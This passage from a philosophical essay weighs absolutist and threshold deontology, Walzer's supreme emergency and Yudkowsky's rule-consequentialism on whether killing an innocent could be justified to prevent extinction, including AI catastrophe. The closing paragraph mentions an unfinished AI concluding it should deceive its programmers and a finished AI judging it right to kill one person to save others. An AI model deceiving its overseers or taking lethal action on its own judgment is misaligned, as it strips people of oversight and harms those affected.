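In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Michael Moore list six replies that a believer in moral prohibitions can give to such cases, and find only two plausible. Absolutists say that the policewoman must not shoot, even though everyone will die. Threshold deontologists say that she may shoot, because moral prohibitions hold only until the harm of keeping them passes some very high level. Moore holds the second view, which Alexander has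 criticized for years.

### Letting the world perish

Immanuel Kant endorsed the old Latin maxim "do justice though the world perish". In 1795 he interpreted it to mean that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perished, which is much easier to accept than the literal maxim. He went further two years later, when he discussed whether a state might spare a condemned criminal who agreed to undergo dangerous medical experiments. He linked the idea to the saying that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish, which the high priest Caiaphas uses in John's Gospel to argue for killing Jesus. Kant replied that if justice goes, human life on Earth no longer has any value.

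That is a reasonable thing to fear from a society that gives up justice whenever it would gain enough by doing so, but it does not fit the porter's case well. If the policewoman shoots, she commits one murder, and 8 billion people survive with the same courts they had before.

John Henry Newman, the English convert to Catholicism, went further than Kant. He wrote in 1850 that, according to the Catholic Church, it would be better for everyone on Earth to starve in agony than for one person to commit a minor sin, such as a lie that harmed nobody. Newman believed that death is a temporary loss and that sin offends God, so for him no number of deaths is as bad as one sin. His position is consistent, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't share his beliefs about God and the afterlife.

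Anscombe refused to discuss how much would have to be at stake to justify murder. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* she wrote that if someone thinks in advance that it is open to question whether executing the innocent should be ruled out, she does not want to argue with him, because "he shows a corrupt mind". Alexander and Moore call this kind of answer a rhetorical excess and put it down to impatience. That is a little unfair, because a person who has agreed that murder is justified when enough is at stake is likely to start looking for such cases. This danger is a reason not to discuss killing the porter, but it does not explain why the policewoman must spare him.

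Other absolutists appeal to providence, God's government of the world. In *God and the Soul* (1969), Peter Geach, a philosopher and Anscombe's husband, considered the case of a person who can keep one of God's absolute prohibitions only by breaking another. He answered that God could ensure that nobody faces such a choice except through their own fault, and that believing in God does affect what one expects to happen. His argument does not quite cover the policewoman, who can obey every prohibition by putting her gun away. To apply it to her, one must also assume that God would prevent situations where obeying the prohibitions would lead to everyone's death.

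Anscombe came close to assuming this at the end of *War and Murder*. She wrote that Christians who were prepared to massacre Russian cities to save the Church must be prepared to tell God, "We could not obey your commandments, for we did not believe your promises." She had in mind the promise that the Church will last until the end of the world, which has no date attached. A Christian can believe the promise completely and still think the world might end tonight because the porter's heart kept beating. Riedener's remark that believers still check their brakes applies here.

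Belief in providence can also support the prohibition without any prediction about what God will prevent. Grisez and Finnis pointed out that Christians believe God permits an evil only because he can bring a greater good out of it. If people ought to do whatever leads to the most good overall, then anyone who attempts a crime and succeeds may conclude that it was for the best, since God would otherwise have stopped it. The principle of doing the most good would then amount to "try anything". They concluded that God is responsible for the overall good of history, and that human beings are responsible for keeping his commandments. The argument is effective against Christians who weigh consequences. An atheist can answer that he judges acts by the results he can foresee, and that no God takes care of the rest.

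The remaining absolutist argument concerns what killing does to the killer. Socrates held that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it, and Finnis, like John Paul II, thinks that a choice to kill stays in the character of the person who made it, whatever good comes of it. Many people find this argument self-centered, and Alexander and Moore report the complaint that it has "a narcissistic flavor" because it lets each of us avoid doing wrong while the world gets much worse. People admire a soldier who gives up his life for his friends, and a critic could ask why the policewoman should not give up her innocence to save 8 billion strangers.

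An absolutist should say that shooting the porter is wrong because it would take his life, not because she would lose her innocence. That answers the charge of narcissism. But the porter is going to die tonight anyway, so she is defending him against an act that would deprive him of very little.

### The victim who would die anyway

Killing one innocent person to save five others usually takes decades of life from someone who was in no danger. Extinction is different because the victim would die too. If the policewoman does nothing, the porter dies a few hours later with everybody else.

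Alexander and Moore describe several cases in which everyone will die unless one person is killed. In one, the people in a lifeboat will all starve unless they kill and eat one passenger. In another, a tyrant will shoot a whole village unless the villagers choose one of their own to die. Deontologists who distinguish causing a death from hastening one would permit these killings. Those who base morality on a right not to be used for other people's benefit would not, since the passengers still use the person they eat.

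In 1884, English judges ruled on the lifeboat case of Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a sick cabin boy and eaten his body to survive until a ship found them. The judges asked who could be trusted to decide when such a killing was necessary, and noted that the sailors had picked the weakest person in the boat. They upheld the prohibition and convicted both men of murder, but the Crown reduced the death sentence to six months in prison.

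The Catholic tradition treats deliberately hastening an innocent person's death as killing, which is why it condemns euthanasia even for a patient with hours to live. The porter might also volunteer. Anyone who bases the prohibition on his rights would then have no objection, so the policewoman should at least ask him. Aquinas would still object, because the plan works only through the porter's death, and Aquinas forbids suicide even to avoid a greater evil.

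Still, this is a serious argument for shooting, though it loses most of its force when the disaster is less than certain. If the chance of extinction is 10%, the porter has a 90% chance of surviving, so killing him takes away most of the life he could ordinarily expect. Anyone using the argument to defend a real measure would need to show that its victims would almost certainly have died anyway.

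### Alexander's objections to a threshold

Moore set out his view in a 1989 article on torture. According to Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore holds that a person may not kill or torture one innocent to save two or three others, even though the result would be better, but that the same act becomes permissible and perhaps mandatory if enough people are at risk. Moore's view gives the answer most people want in the porter's case, since 8 billion must be above any threshold.

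Alexander's first objection is that nobody can say where the threshold lies. If the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 1,000 lives saved, why not 900 or 2,000? He suspects that deontologists added thresholds only to escape an embarrassing counterexample, and Hurd (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, summarizes his worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary". Moore replied that nobody can say how many stones make a heap either, yet heaps exist. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but a heap is just a lot of stones, and the reply doesn't explain why a murder should become a duty at the threshold.

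Another of Alexander's objections is harder to meet. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and 999 miners are trapped by rising water. Rescuers can save them only by killing an innocent man, which they may not do. But if one of the rescuers pushes a passer-by into the mine, 1,000 people are in danger, so the rescuers may kill the innocent man and save everyone in the mine, including the passer-by. On this view, putting one more person in danger has turned a murder into a permissible act, and perhaps a duty.

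Moore could forbid people to push anyone into the mine, but a passer-by might still stumble in by accident. The innocent man's life would then depend on that accident.

It is also unclear how to reason once the threshold has been reached. If ordinary consequentialism takes over, the rescuers may kill 999 innocent people to save 1,000, although they could not have killed one to save 999. Alexander and Moore discuss a sliding scale that avoids this by raising the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong. Suppose 1,000 people must be saved for each innocent person killed. The rescuers may then kill one person to save 1,000, but they may not kill two. To prevent certain extinction, the scale would permit a government to kill up to 8 million innocent people. The scale also looks very much like a form of consequentialism that counts a death one causes 1,000 times as much as a death one fails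 to prevent, since the two give the same verdicts.

These difficulties hardly affect the porter's case, because no plausible threshold is higher than 8 billion, but they matter for the measures people actually discuss, where the number of people at risk is a forecast.

### Thresholds and forecasts

Alexander and Moore's examples mostly concern people who will certainly die. People who fear AI can only estimate the probability of catastrophe, so a threshold deontologist has to decide whether to multiply the number of possible deaths by that probability when judging whether the threshold is met.

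Suppose he does, and sets the threshold at one million expected deaths, a thousand times higher than in the mine. Killing one innocent person is then permissible if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in 8,000. Someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5% need only believe that the killing would remove 1/400 of the risk. If the threshold is 100 million, the killing has to remove a quarter of the risk on the 5% estimate, but only about 1/76 on Yudkowsky's 95%. Counting future people removes the remaining protection. On Riedener's figure of 100 million billion people still to come, an act that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 12.5 million meets even a threshold of 8 billion expected deaths.

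A threshold measured in expected deaths would also always be exceeded. If there had been a 1% chance each year since the 1950s of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, that would have been 10 million expected deaths a year. Anyone who thought an assassination would cut that by a tenth could have claimed the exception in any of those years. Moore meant the threshold for rare catastrophes, but counting expected deaths would make the exception available every year and leave the prohibition with no practical force.

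A threshold deontologist can avoid this problem by refusing to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. The exception would then apply only when the disaster will almost certainly happen and the killing will almost certainly prevent it. This excludes every AI measure that anyone has proposed, because there is no agreement that an AI catastrophe is almost certain and no single killing would prevent one. But if the policewoman may shoot when extinction is certain, it is hard to tell her that she must let the porter live when the chance is 90% and more than 7 billion deaths are expected. Whoever sets the limit at 99% has to defend that number just as Moore has to defend his.

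### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer's "supreme emergency" is the best-known attempt to allow one exception to the prohibition without allowing others. Winston Churchill used the phrase to argue for bombing German cities, and Walzer turned it into a doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Under the doctrine, a government may deliberately attack civilians only in a supreme emergency. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, explains that the danger must meet two conditions. It must be imminent, meaning that it is present and real and leaves leaders no other way to fight. It must also be "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as a massacre on a huge scale, and not just a lost war.

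Walzer thought that Britain met both conditions while it faced Nazi Germany alone, from the second half of 1940 until 1942, and that it could then permissibly bomb German cities. In his view, the emergency was over once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Germany had begun to lose battles. He condemned the later raids on Germany and the destruction of Japanese cities.

Bellamy rejects the exception even for 1940, because Britain had help from Canada, Australia and India, and had options other than bombing cities. Walzer knew that there were other options and called his version of events a "morally important fantasy". Bellamy also argues that attacking civilians is bad strategy, because it diverts forces from fighting the enemy's army, and that Walzer cannot base civilian immunity on human rights and then cancel it whenever a community is in enough danger. Lund's *Reconsidering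 "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) argues that Walzer is consistent because the exception is "tightly cabined". Igor Primoratz thinks it is not tight enough, and in *Civilian immunity, supreme emergency, and moral disaster* (2011) he proposes a stricter version on which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong".

Walzer's conditions are far harder to meet in the case of AI than a threshold of expected deaths. Fear of a future danger, however grave, does not count, so a 10% estimate of catastrophe from a system nobody has built does not suspend the prohibition. A government also could not claim that it had no alternative while a treaty was still possible. The porter's case meets both conditions.

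The doctrine may be useless if, as MIRI fears, nobody sees the danger until it is too late to stop it. Walzer's defenders have to accept this, but they can reply that the exception concerns only the deliberate killing of civilians, and that a government can do many other things earlier.

Walzer also had human enemies in mind. The civilians he allowed Britain to bomb belonged to the nation threatening it, whereas an AI that has escaped control has no cities, and the porter does not belong to its side. His exception also covers more than the threat of extinction, because he set the standard at the survival of a community, not of humanity. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to subjugate its people could claim a supreme emergency even with no risk of extinction. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether one's enemies could use the exception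 too. If they can, both sides in an AI race might claim it at the same time.

Bellamy's own proposal is more useful. He wants an absolute ban on targeting civilians, but he thinks a graver emergency allows leaders to take greater risks with civilian lives when they attack military targets. A government facing an imminent catastrophe could therefore accept more unintended deaths in a strike on a data center than in a lesser crisis, but it could not kill researchers' families to make the researchers stop. This follows from double effect's condition of proportionate reason and needs no exception to the Pauline principle. The proposal doesn't help the policewoman, because the porter is her only possible target.

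### Taking on guilt

Walzer thinks that even in the emergency, the German civilians kept their rights and Britain violated them by bombing. Benbaji points out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that, on this view, statesmen who use the exception violate their victims' rights "just like terrorists". Walzer approved of Britain's decision after the war not to honor Arthur Harris, who had commanded the bombers.

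This idea goes back to a 1973 essay by Walzer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that he borrowed its title from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. Walzer argued that nobody can govern without sometimes overriding a basic moral principle, and that a good politician does so when necessary and knows he is guilty.

Two Protestant theologians had already considered this problem. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a German Lutheran pastor, joined a group in military intelligence that was plotting against Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him in 1943, and the regime hanged him in April 1945. In his unfinished *Ethics* he wrote that the sinless Jesus took other people's guilt on himself out of love, and that anyone who acts responsibly for others must be willing to become guilty too. He argued that a person who refuses puts his own innocence above his neighbour's need, and becomes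 guiltier as a result. Bonhoeffer scorned Kant's claim that one must answer truthfully when a murderer asks whether one's friend is hiding in the house.

He allowed such acts only in extreme necessity, when no law could settle what to do. The law stays in force, and the person who breaks it has to admit his guilt and rely on God's mercy. Nobody may turn the exception into a new rule. On this view, a government could not write a permission to kill innocent people into a treaty or a military doctrine, because it would be excusing itself in advance.

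Bonhoeffer is weak authority for killing the porter. Hitler was not innocent, and Aquinas's early remarks on usurpers come close to permitting a plot against him. The bomb that the conspirators set off in July 1944 missed Hitler and killed four other men, one of them a stenographer. The conspirators did not aim at the stenographer, and his death did nothing for their plan, so a defender of double effect would ask only whether the attempt was proportionate to the risk. Scholars still dispute whether Bonhoeffer approved of the assassination attempt. Catholic moralists would also find it hard to understand how the policewoman could be guilty of doing what she ought to do, since her guilt would mean that she ought not to have done it. Alexander and Moore say that a morality that both requires and forbids the same act would be "a kind of cruel joke on the human race". Repentance makes the difficulty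 worse because it includes a resolve not to sin again, so a policewoman who would do the same tomorrow has not repented, even if she tells her priest that she is sorry.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr expected no one to escape guilt. He argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that nations and classes behave more selfishly than the individuals in them, and that only power can restrain them. In 1940 he attacked Christian pacifists who would not choose between tyranny and war because both were evil. He thought that people in politics usually have to choose the lesser evil, and that staying out of the struggle helped the tyrant. He would have thought that people in politics could not always keep to Paul VI's distinction between tolerating a lesser evil and doing one.

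Niebuhr's judgments about the atomic bomb show that the idea of a lesser evil settles little. In 1946 he signed a report by American Protestant theologians that called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki morally indefensible. James Conant, who had helped direct the bomb project, wrote to complain. Niebuhr replied that the report should have made clearer that eventually using the bomb to shorten the war would have been justified. He objected mostly to the lack of a warning. Someone weighing lesser evils can hold both opinions, but doing so requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which neither Niebuhr nor Conant knew.

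Niebuhr thought that people are most dangerous when they are sure of their own righteousness, and that nations nearly always describe their interests as the good of mankind. This should trouble anyone who believes that only his company or country can save the world from AI. The risk of self-deception is also a reason to keep strict rules, even if the rules are not absolute.

### The consequentialist case for firm rules

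Yudkowsky gave the secular version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thinks evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then to use that power for themselves. A person's sense that seizing power would be altruistic is therefore poor evidence that it would be. He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware and proposes rules to correct for the fault, such as a ban on murder that holds "even for the good of the tribe".

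He chose the wording carefully. A rule that forbade only murders that *seem* beneficial would stop nobody, because every murderer would insist that his own really was beneficial. The rule therefore has to cover murders that really are beneficial.

In a follow-up essay the same month, he added that some kinds of act go disastrously wrong for reasons the planner never considered. Yudkowsky objects to allowing for both problems by redoing the calculation with a margin for error, because the same unreliable mind would choose the margin. He says he had noticed that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules, which is telling if true.

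Someone who believes in expected value can still object to the prohibition. Suppose that of every 10,000 people who conclude that they must commit a murder to save humanity, only one is right. A rule that let them all go ahead would kill 10,000 people and save 8 billion. On these figures, the prohibition does better only if each mistaken murder also raises the risk of extinction by about one in 10,000, perhaps by wrecking a treaty or starting a war. So the fact that such people are usually wrong is not enough to justify the prohibition when everyone's life is at stake. Yudkowsky also has to show that their mistakes endanger everyone or that nobody in their position can be trusted with this calculation, and he believes both.

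A related essay by Yudkowsky, *Prices or Bindings?*, gives a different reason for keeping a rule whatever the consequences. In its example, a man tells a confessor that he plans to wipe out humanity tomorrow. If people knew that the confessor would break his promise of secrecy to save the world, the man would never have come, and the confessor would have had no chance to talk him out of it. A reader in a later discussion of the essay says that Yudkowsky is not putting honor above the world, because keeping his word is what gives him "the opportunity to save the world". Governments that negotiate over AI have a similar reason to keep their word, since a state known to break any agreement when it thinks extinction is at stake will have trouble finding partners for an agreement about extinction.

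In practice, these arguments lead Yudkowsky to nearly the same conclusions as an absolutist. Both would tell anyone planning to kill an AI researcher to stop, and neither would change that answer if the estimated risk of catastrophe were higher. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he adds that a person who offered his soul to save the world would find that "the Devil is not buying", but an absolutist would refuse to make that trade even if it would save the world.

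Yudkowsky acknowledges this difference. He says he does not think the prohibitions are right in themselves, and that the maxim about ends and means is just consequentialism applied one level up. He imagines someone who, asked to push one person in front of a train to save five, replies that no human being could ever know that it would work. Yudkowsky thinks this reply is a dodge, because people can be forced into such situations. In the follow-up he doubts that he can endorse any rule that binds people regardless of what they know. His argument for keeping the rule does not apply to the policewoman, who knows everything for certain.

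Yudkowsky's hardest real example is the *Hydro*, a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme in 1944. A watchman caught Knut Haukelid and his fellow saboteurs on board, but let them be when Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought of warning him, decided it would endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky hopes desperately never to face such a choice, but says he cannot speak a word against Haukelid's.

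The Catholic tradition would divide the operation differently. The saboteurs aimed to destroy the heavy water, and the passengers' deaths did not contribute to that, so under double effect the sinking might be permissible if the danger was grave enough and they had no safer way to stop the shipment. Aquinas would have condemned the story about the Gestapo, if it was a lie, whatever its consequences.

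The two views give opposite answers when the agent is an AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a biological adaptation, which a well-designed AI would not have. He would therefore not be alarmed if such an AI judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five, though he would expect it to find a better option first. He was more cautious about an unfinished AI, and wanted it to shut itself down if it ever concluded that it should deceive its programmers. By this reasoning, a finished and trustworthy AI in the policewoman's place could be permitted to kill the porter. Aquinas attributes a deed to whoever authorizes it, so on his view the people who gave the AI that permission would have murdered the porter.
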